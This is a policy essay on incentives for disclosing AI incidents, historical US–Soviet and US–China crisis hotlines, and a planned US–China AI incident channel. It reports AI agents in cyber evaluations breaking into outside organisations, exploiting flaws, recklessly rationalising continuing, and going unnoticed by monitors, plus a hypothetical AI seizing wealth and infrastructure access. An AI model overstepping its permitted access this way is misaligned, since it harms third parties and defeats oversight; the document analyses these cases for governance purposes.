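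In the first three cases in the table, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it afterwards. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, stress that neither Anthropic nor its victims had noticed anything. Better monitoring of tests would have shortened the months before discovery, but stricter disclosure deadlines would not have.

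States and companies can also benefit from not knowing about a problem. Health economists have pointed out that a country reluctant to report outbreaks is likely to spend less on detecting them, and the same reasoning applies to a company that expects to be punished for whatever it finds. Looking is also expensive. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said its review was costing more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic eventually ran a first scan over about 481 million records of model activity. If the law penalises developers only for what they know, those that skip this work are better off than those that do it, so a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

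Disclosing quickly can also make the explanation of an incident less accurate. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The first account had the dates and victims right, but its explanation was too favourable to the company. A government receiving an early warning should likewise expect accurate basic facts but an explanation that favours the sender.

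Disclosure can also help other organisations, a benefit that the inequality leaves out. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's quick search, which led to warnings for organisations that OpenAI had never heard of. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces breaches at three laboratories to a single outside supplier of tests. An early report about that supplier could have helped all its customers, but the company that reported it would have received almost none of the benefit.

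### Costs particular to AI

A warning about an AI system can reveal what the system can do. When OpenAI explained how its agents reached Hugging Face, it also showed competitors and foreign governments that its models could find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models mostly used weak passwords and other basic methods, so its disclosure revealed much less. Rival states have even more to lose from revealing capabilities to each other. Triolo told VOA that how long the planned US–China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

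The sender of a notification may also be blamed for an attack. A government that says "one of our companies' systems did this" confirms the part of the victim's case that is hardest to prove. If the victim does not believe that it was an accident, the government gets no credit for its honesty.

Companies that disclose an incident already risk legal liability. Marles has said that the Medicare breach raises questions about whether OpenAI broke the law, and a government taskforce is looking into it. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* reports that Australia is also considering criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences, with proposals planned for 2027. An executive at another company could conclude that OpenAI should not have sent the email.

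Foreign governments could go further and ban a developer's products or restrict its supply of chips, which would be the closest parallel to the flight bans on South Africa. Australia has done neither and still wants American AI companies to invest there. Disclosure could also reduce investor confidence, though nobody has shown by how much. Developers also lose time to competitors if they have to stop work after finding a breach. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cyber evaluations on the day its search began.

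When a government decides whether to warn other countries, it considers its companies' losses as well as its own. A warning usually reaches other countries only if both the company and the government decide to disclose the event. If each disclosed 70% of events (an invented figure) and decided independently, other countries would be warned of only 49% of them.

### Making disclosure the better choice

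Independent detection does the most to discourage concealment, because penalties deter more when concealment is likely to be discovered, but it is also the weakest point in handling AI incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach did not. Albanese said that his government's investigation would examine why its systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

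Outsiders can also investigate using a developer's own records and staff. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine records from beyond the dates of the four incidents and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. METR might find something that Anthropic missed or would have preferred not to investigate. But the arrangement initially runs for only eight weeks, and it is voluntary, so a company with more to hide could decline to offer such access.

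Tying help to reporting encouraged countries to report meningitis because they badly needed the vaccine. A developer needs very little from a foreign government once its agent has stopped. It needs much more if the system is still running abroad, or if strangers have installed malicious software that a model published, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents. Offers of help should therefore encourage warnings about spreading emergencies, but they will do little to encourage reports of near misses and contained incidents.

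Whistleblowers make concealment more likely to be exposed. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon in Beijing, told journalists that the city's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. Within weeks, officials raised Beijing's count from 37 to more than 300, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts. An AI engineer could do something similar, but she might be prosecuted for revealing secrets if she told a foreign government about an unreleased model. A protected channel for reporting to a domestic agency, or to an international body that her government has accepted, would be safer, though neither helps if nobody in the company knows about the event.

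Protection from punishment can weaken one reason to conceal an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports to a regulator. It suggests separate systems for the two purposes. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, alongside its mandatory rules.

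Complete immunity for developers that report a breach gives them less reason to build secure test environments. A reduced penalty has this problem much less, because a heavy fine deters very little when regulators rarely discover breaches. In a hypothetical case, a breach carries a fine of $100 million and a hidden breach has a 5% chance of discovery, so a developer that hides one expects to pay $5 million. If the regulator cuts the fine to $10 million for a prompt report and raises it to $400 million for concealment, hiding the breach costs $20 million on average, so the developer reports it and pays $10 million. The developer's expected cost of a breach doubles from $5 million to $10 million, even though the fine for companies that report is a tenth of the old one.

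Regulators can limit which reports earn protection from penalties. The American aviation regulator waives penalties for people who report a violation within ten days to a separate agency, NASA, but only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. A similar rule for AI could exclude developers that ignored earlier alarms or repeated a known mistake.

States are harder to protect this way because no regulator has authority over them to set the two fines. Rival governments could promise not to sanction each other over promptly reported accidents. But Worsnop's problem applies here too, because a leader facing an angry public might well break that promise, and the government that had the accident would know this when deciding whether to report it.

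## Hotlines and incident-prevention agreements between rival powers

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warning each other of several kinds of dangerous event and built the equipment to do so, although no regulator could punish them for staying silent. The United States later set up similar lines with China, but Chinese officials have often not answered them.

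### The Washington–Moscow line

In the early 1960s, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent messages to a telegraph company's runner. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the young man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced both governments that this method was too slow.

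The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct link on 20 June 1963. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* reserves the link for emergencies and requires each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the link was a set of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each side typed in its own language, and the other side translated.

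The Moscow-Washington hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line, but officials chose text, which gives the recipient time to think. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that they did so for fear that an outburst, a clumsy phrase or a bad translation in a spoken conversation could raise the risk of war.

Neither leader sent a substantive message for almost four years. On the morning of 5 June 1967, with Israel and its Arab neighbours at war, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by the end of the war on 10 June. Johnson's first reply began "Comrade Kosygin", because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the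 US ambassador to Moscow, recalled that the Soviets wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

The best use of the line came on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and Johnson was sending aircraft to the scene, which the Soviets could have taken for an American attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin passed the information to Cairo. Thompson thought the message made a big impression in Moscow.

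Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, "including military" action, if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text himself to confirm those words. Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down, but Johnson sent a calm one, and the two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The fighting stopped that day. Simon and Simon credit level-headed American decisions more than the line itself, and point out that no one had used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most.

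They also found that the rest of Soviet diplomacy could not keep up with the hotline. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces, which was what Kosygin wanted, but Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Moscow had authorised this as a fallback, but Thompson believed that Washington would probably have agreed to include the withdrawal.

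### Nuclear accidents and ships at sea

The 1963 agreement set up a hotline but did not specify which events required a message. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 specified some of them. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as published by the State Department, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference and this could create a risk of war. It must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly through the hotline.

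The duty to report unidentified objects is unusual because it applies before a government knows what it has detected, and it is also the hardest to obey. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely showed five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to escalate the alert. A call to Washington would have revealed to the Americans that the system was unreliable. If the attack had been real, the call would have used up some of the few minutes left to respond. The false alarm became public only in the 1990s.

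Accidents between warships were much more common. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews buzzed, bumped and pretended to attack one another. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing all its crew. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 in two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to keeping the talks practical and away from political attention.

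The agreement sets rules for how commanders behave when they meet. Ships must stay clear of each other's formations and must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships. Crews explain what they are doing with coded signals that need no translation, such as one that means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". According to FAS, the agreement also provides for advance notice of dangerous activities (generally three to five days), the exchange of information about incidents through naval attachés, and a yearly meeting to review how the agreement is working.

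*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their own Incidents at Sea Agreement, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes these figures from another author, and relations between the two countries were already improving, so the agreement probably doesn't account for the whole decline. But no serious incident occurred when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

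The yearly meeting may have been the most valuable part of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight violations around one of its ships, the USS Harlan County, and the head of the navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. The meeting went ahead after a Pentagon lawyer argued that it existed to settle exactly such complaints (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans skipped the lavish entertainment outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

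John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at these meetings. The US Navy in turn had changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records one in July of that year.

The agreement did not help when the two sides disagreed about whose ships were allowed in an area. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the United States claimed a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied.

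### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

Because a leaders' hotline is poorly suited to routine notices, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine as well. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, and the centres became offices for exchanging the notices that other treaties required.

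The American NRRC runs three eight-hour shifts, always with a Russian speaker on duty, and its officers follow written procedures. Standard formats let them process a message without first working out what kind it is. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff test the line with Moscow every two hours. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in its first year, about five a day, and later handled more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

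Missile launches were among the first subjects of these agreements. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement required notice only of launches towards the other country. The 1988 agreement on launch notification requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile test, so radar officers can check any test they detect against a notice they already have.

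The centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert, and the usual line from the Pentagon to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. This took little effort because the staff and the line were already in place. Gottemoeller and Zhukov treat the episode as evidence that the centres reduce the risk of war by mistake, though they concede that nobody can prove it. Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States, so she is not a neutral judge, but the example is a good one.

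### Warnings that did not get through

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket, and Russian radar crews saw what could have been a missile. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent to Russia's risk reduction centre would have prevented the scare. They are probably right, because the centre belonged to the defence ministry, though someone there would still have had to tell the radar crews.

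India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile carried no warhead and landed near the town of Mian Channu without hurting anyone. The two armies had a hotline between their heads of operations, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day, and India did not admit the accident until 11 March.

When India fired a conventional cruise missile by mistake, neither of its agreements with Pakistan on missile tests and nuclear accidents clearly applied. One covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the other covers accidents with nuclear weapons. Indian officials therefore had a hotline but no rule that required them to use it. Pakistan had tracked the missile and chose not to retaliate, but it might have retaliated if tensions had been higher.

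Russia and the United States also tried to share their warning data directly. They did so temporarily over the new year in 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at an air base in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug set off false alarms. That arrangement worked, and it had a deadline that neither government could move. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow, with no such deadline, where officers from both countries would watch for launches together. It never opened, because officials argued over taxes and over who would be liable for accidents during the work, and then relations worsened over missile defence.

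### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have at least as many of these agreements as the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. They announced a telephone line between their leaders in 1998 and agreed in 2008 on the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. They added video to the military link in 2015 and set up a line for cybercrime in 2016. A maritime consultative agreement of January 1998 set up meetings about safety at sea. Two non-binding memoranda from 2014 cover notice of major military activities and conduct when ships and aircraft meet.

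The U.S.-China military link is slow by design. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call requires 48 hours' notice. That works for a planned exercise but is too slow to help after a collision.

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace what happened when American officials tried to get through.

| Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
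|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls Jiang Zemin, China's leader | No answer for several days |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | An answer after 12 hours |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages ask for its return | The ship acknowledges them, then ignores them |
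| 2020: China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, calls his counterpart | The call goes through |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | No contact |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary asks for a call on the military link | China refuses |

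Accounts of the first two cases differ. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001, but Freeman and McFarland describe an ambassador's call in 2001.

The maritime agreement was little more useful after the collision, which killed the Chinese pilot and left the American crew in detention for 11 days. China and the United States held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, more than five months later. They had a forum for discussing safety but, unlike the American and Soviet navies, no agreed rules of behaviour.

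### Why China leaves calls unanswered

Freeman and McFarland's explanation, which gives their paper its title, is that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. From Beijing's point of view, the danger of a collision is useful because it discourages these operations, and a crisis line that reduced the danger would make it easier for the United States to continue them.

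Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who opposed an incidents-at-sea agreement with China, describes the same disagreement from the American side. He argues that the Soviet and American navies both wanted freedom to sail the world's oceans, while China and the United States read the law of the sea in opposite ways. He adds that fishing boats and civilian patrol ships do much of the harassing, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them. He also argued that China's navy was too weak to treat as an equal, but that is harder to defend now that China's navy has more warships than the American one.

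Others emphasise how Beijing makes decisions. Chinese officials who talk to a foreign government without instructions can face suspicion of foreign influence, so they don't answer the hotline until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which gives a leader who shares this view a reason to delay answering.

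If the main problem is slow decisions, better procedures should help. Ruhl has suggested a text line on which a junior official can confirm receipt without replying, which would have been useful in 2001, when an answer eventually came. But slow decisions do not explain 2023, when China's defence ministry raised a political objection, saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The successful call of 2020 is also easier to explain by interests than by procedure, because China was the side that feared an attack and wanted reassurance.

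Karson and Koh accept that existing lines have become political, but argue that a channel would survive better if civilian agencies ran it, limited it to technical facts and used it regularly between emergencies. The yearly meetings between the American and Soviet navies support the case for regular use and a narrow subject. So does the line between the risk reduction centres, which stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

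China's record is less encouraging. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled maritime safety meetings with the United States, even though they were narrow and technical. It also suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs, so a civilian host doesn't guarantee that a channel will survive. Yet China has accepted routine notification with some of its neighbours. It exchanges military data every year with Russia and three Central Asian states, and allows inspections near their shared borders, under agreements signed in 1996 and 1997. Those agreements also limit forces near the border, so they restrain the activity that worries Beijing instead of making it safer. I think this is the strongest evidence for the seatbelt argument, and it suggests that a channel will last longer if China doesn't see it as approval of something it opposes.

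Freeman and McFarland argue that governments should keep negotiating crisis lines but stop relying on them. They recommend quiet contacts that neither government would gain much from publicly cancelling, such as regular meetings between designated officials and talks between retired generals and admirals. Such unofficial contacts helped in 2020 by conveying China's fears to the Pentagon before Milley called.

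### What separates the lines that worked

Few crises are on the public record and most messages remain secret, so any list of the conditions for successful crisis communication is tentative. The clearest pattern is that a message gets through when the recipient fears the event it explains. Moscow wanted to know why American aircraft were flying towards Egypt in 1967 and why American forces were on alert in 2001. Beijing needed an explanation much less in 2023, because the balloon over the United States was its own.

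Notifications also need to reach the people who might misread the event. Norway sent its notice to diplomats, but the radar operators were the ones who needed it. A contact point should therefore be close to such people, and its staff should be allowed to acknowledge and forward a message before their leaders have decided how to interpret it. Regular use keeps the channel working and helps both sides find faults.

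The rules have to specify which events require a message. The 1971 agreement did this for nuclear accidents, and the Indian case shows what can happen when an accident fits neither of two definitions. A notification rule works best when a state gains nothing by staying silent. Russia still supports launch notices even though New START expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia loses little by sending them, because American satellites would detect the launches anyway. China reportedly gave the United States little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026, so states do not always give adequate notice even of launches that others can detect.

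## Direct channels for AI incidents between the United States and China

By the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor China had published anything about which events their planned AI incident channel covers, who answers it, or whether anyone has used it. Researchers have been designing such channels since 2024, and they disagree about most of the choices the two governments still have to make.

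### What the two governments have agreed

The agreement grew out of the presidents' meeting in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a result, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Each government then published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

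| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

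The two versions are so close that negotiators probably agreed on the rest of the wording and let each side name the technology. President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Neither text defines its term. The difference matters little as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it would matter if someone later argued that an ordinary agent breaking into a website was not a "super intelligence" incident. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) uses *shijian* in its headline, a general Chinese word for an event or incident that doesn't imply fault.

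Two days after the Chinese text appeared, China's commerce ministry said the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They had already held a first session, according to the ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the channel is separate from the dialogue, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes, so the trade negotiators may or may not run it.

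Bessent described the channel again in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The word "serious", which does not appear in the September texts, suggests a threshold, but Bessent did not say where it would lie.

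Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor Bessent's mentioned the incident channel.

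The governments have not published the details an official would need to use the line: its start date, the events that call for a message, the information a message should contain, the contact points on each side, and the time allowed for a reply. Neither government has announced a test of the line.

### Three designs

In the broadest proposal, Ruhl (2024) suggested a hotline for both civilian and military AI incidents, which could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing ones. He would add an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The new agreement could also require each country to give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons.

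Karson and Koh, writing for IAPS, propose a smaller, civilian channel for sharing technical facts. It would be bilateral and voluntary, and would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and unintended effects across borders. A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Officials would use other channels for attacks clearly carried out by a state.

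IAPS has also proposed a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren give it four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, writing notification procedures, and reviewing past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Godek and Elmgren adapted this structure from the 1998 maritime consultative agreement, which did little to settle the 2001 aircraft collision but is still in use. The two militaries met under the agreement in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

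Governments can use both a channel and a dialogue. An official can send an urgent message through the channel without waiting for the next meeting, but governments need the meetings to agree beforehand on what such a message should look like. Karson and Koh themselves suggest placing the channel within or alongside a standing dialogue.

### Leaders or technicians, soldiers or civilians

Ruhl wants leaders to be able to use the line. In one of his scenarios, China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating wealth on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and China and the United States have minutes to act together. Only someone very senior could approve joint action that quickly. But heads of government cannot judge technical evidence such as server logs, and a call between presidents makes a technical problem political.

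Karson and Koh propose that technical staff read a notification before it goes up the political chain, but those staff may have no authority to act on it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" because, in both governments, the people who know how to test a model mostly have no decision-making power, while the officials who make decisions lack that technical knowledge.

Analysts fault the makeup of the delegations at the first official AI talks between the two countries, held in Geneva in May 2024, but disagree about what was wrong with it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society thinks the American team was also too diplomatic, because it came from the White House and the State Department instead of the offices that test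 models. On either account, each side of a direct channel needs a technician who can understand the message and a named official who can act on it.

There are reasons to favour either a civilian or a military line. Karson and Koh prefer civilians because a military line is more politically exposed, and it also raises questions of protocol. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* observes that Washington has long avoided treating China's defence minister as the right counterpart for the US defence secretary. Yet in late 2026 military contacts were more active than civilian ones. Besides the Shanghai meeting, a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the September summit produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

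A purely civilian line would also not cover Ruhl's other main scenario, in which an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US needs to tell China's armed forces that the drone's behaviour is unintended. Godek and Elmgren address this by including military representatives in their dialogue and adapting the existing defence lines for military AI that acts in the physical world. That division makes sense for a drone but is less helpful when a civilian agent accidentally enters a military network, because soldiers are the people most likely to misread the event. A civilian contact point would need an agreed way to tell the armed forces immediately that the intrusion is unintended.

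### Promises and participants

Voluntary channels are easier to agree on because neither government has to accept a duty that might force it to admit something embarrassing, and the US Senate does not have to approve a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the wider dialogue should not be a negotiation. They adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that each country take safety measures in parallel, for its own reasons. But they allow for a possible commitment by the two governments to contact each other between meetings about urgent events.

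That commitment to notify is the part worth making firm. Under a purely voluntary system, if a Chinese company finds an unknown agent on its servers and Washington sends no message, Beijing cannot tell whether the agent came from somewhere else, nobody in America has noticed, or officials chose not to write. A duty to notify would not remove these doubts, but it would make deliberate silence a breach. The duty could be a political promise limited to a few kinds of event, with no penalty for breaking it. Ruhl's idea of announcing training runs is much more demanding, because it would expose a company's commercial plans even when nothing had gone wrong.

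Karson and Koh restrict membership to the two countries because, they argue, these countries lead in advanced AI and every extra member brings another political agenda. But incidents can also involve other countries. OpenAI's agents affected an Australian government portal and a German-language wiki, and Ruhl's stock-market system belonged to a third country. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that bilateral talks could later grow into a wider network of specialist regulators. An existing network of AI safety institutes does not include China, so it cannot simply take on this role. Two members are enough for a first channel, provided that either may pass a warning on to a third state in danger.

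### Who would answer

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. Asia Society considers a wider range of agencies and finds none in either country with both technical skill and enough authority.

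| Possible host | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre; has a new bureau for emerging threats | Little ability to evaluate models |
| CAISI | Testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | No regulatory power; its position is politically contested |
| US Treasury | Bessent leads the current talks and has access to the president | Small staff, and not traditionally an AI agency |
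| National Security Agency | Strong technical knowledge of cyberattacks | An intelligence agency that also conducts offensive operations |
| US Department of Energy | Has evaluated models for nuclear risks in secret since 2024 | Expertise covers only some kinds of incident |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Natural counterpart to the State Department | Lacks technical expertise |
| CAC | Technical knowledge and closeness to senior leaders | Also exists as a Communist Party body, which could complicate its role |
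| He Lifeng's trade team | Leads the current talks | Places AI incidents next to tariff disputes |

CAISI's recent history shows how fragile an expert office can be. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a while. Karson and Koh propose modelling an AI centre on the nuclear centre, where a State Department director works with a military deputy. The AI centre's deputy would come from CAISI, giving the technical staff the support of a diplomatic office.

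### One message from California to Beijing

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu. It is Friday afternoon in California and early Saturday morning in China. Under the arrangement Karson and Koh suggest, a warning would have to pass through seven stages.

1. The company notices. An alarm has to go off, and staff have to recognise the agent as their own and work out that the victim is in China. The message stops here if nobody connects the two, which is how most of the known breaches of 2026 stayed hidden for weeks or months.
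2. The company calls CAISI. Its agreements with developers concern the testing of models and are voluntary, so the company's lawyers may advise waiting until the facts are clearer.
3. CAISI checks the report. It cannot force the company to hand over logs. If the company offers only a vague summary, CAISI may be unable to say whether the agent is still running.
4. The State Department decides to send a notification. Because the channel is voluntary, this is where the message is most likely to stop on purpose. An intelligence agency might object that it reveals too much, or the Treasury might fear upsetting the next round of trade talks.
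5. A duty officer writes it down. The two governments have no shared template or definition of an incident, so a translator may have to guess what "loss of control" means to the other side. Karson and Koh suggest adapting existing formats such as the OECD's.
6. The foreign ministry in Beijing receives it. An official has to be awake, confirm receipt and forward the message to the CAC. If he waits for instructions from above, it may sit there all weekend. Karson and Koh's alternative, with the CAC as lead host, would remove this handover.
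7. The CAC tells the people who need to know. These include the hospital and any police, state security or military officers who are already treating the intrusion as a foreign attack. If only the CAC's own staff read the warning, it has reached Beijing without preventing a misunderstanding.

The first four stages take place entirely within the United States, so even a perfect channel to Beijing would not fix them. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but argue against waiting for it to improve, because setting up a channel also takes time. They are right that both can be done at the same time.

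The example also exposes a difficulty in Karson and Koh's design. If the hospital notices first, Chinese rules could require it to report a sufficiently serious breach within hours, and Beijing might want to ask Washington about the agent before any American official has heard of it. That is a question about attribution, which Karson and Koh exclude with good reason, because arguments about blame could quickly make a technical line unusable. But a malfunction may look like a state attack until someone explains it, so the channel has to allow one neutral question, "Is this system yours?", and a promise to search for the answer.

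### Is it only symbolic?

As of early December, critics could fairly call the channel merely symbolic. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Asia Society warns that a leader's endorsement without capable agencies produces "a channel, not a process". The Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue under the next American president.

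The missing parts of the channel are worth building, and the first steps are easy. The two governments could exchange the names of duty officers, send a test message every day and rehearse a fictional incident before the next summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Governments can announce that they have named contact points and completed a test, so outsiders could check whether such a habit exists even if the messages stay secret. If a year passes without either step, critics' doubts about the channel will have proved justified.

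### Could a government use it to deceive?

A government could deliberately attack its rival and then use the line to call the attack an accident. A government could also send a false warning to make the other side shut down useful systems, or to learn from the reply what the other side can detect. No design can rule out such deception, but governments can already lie through their embassies, and neither side has to believe a message it receives on the new line.

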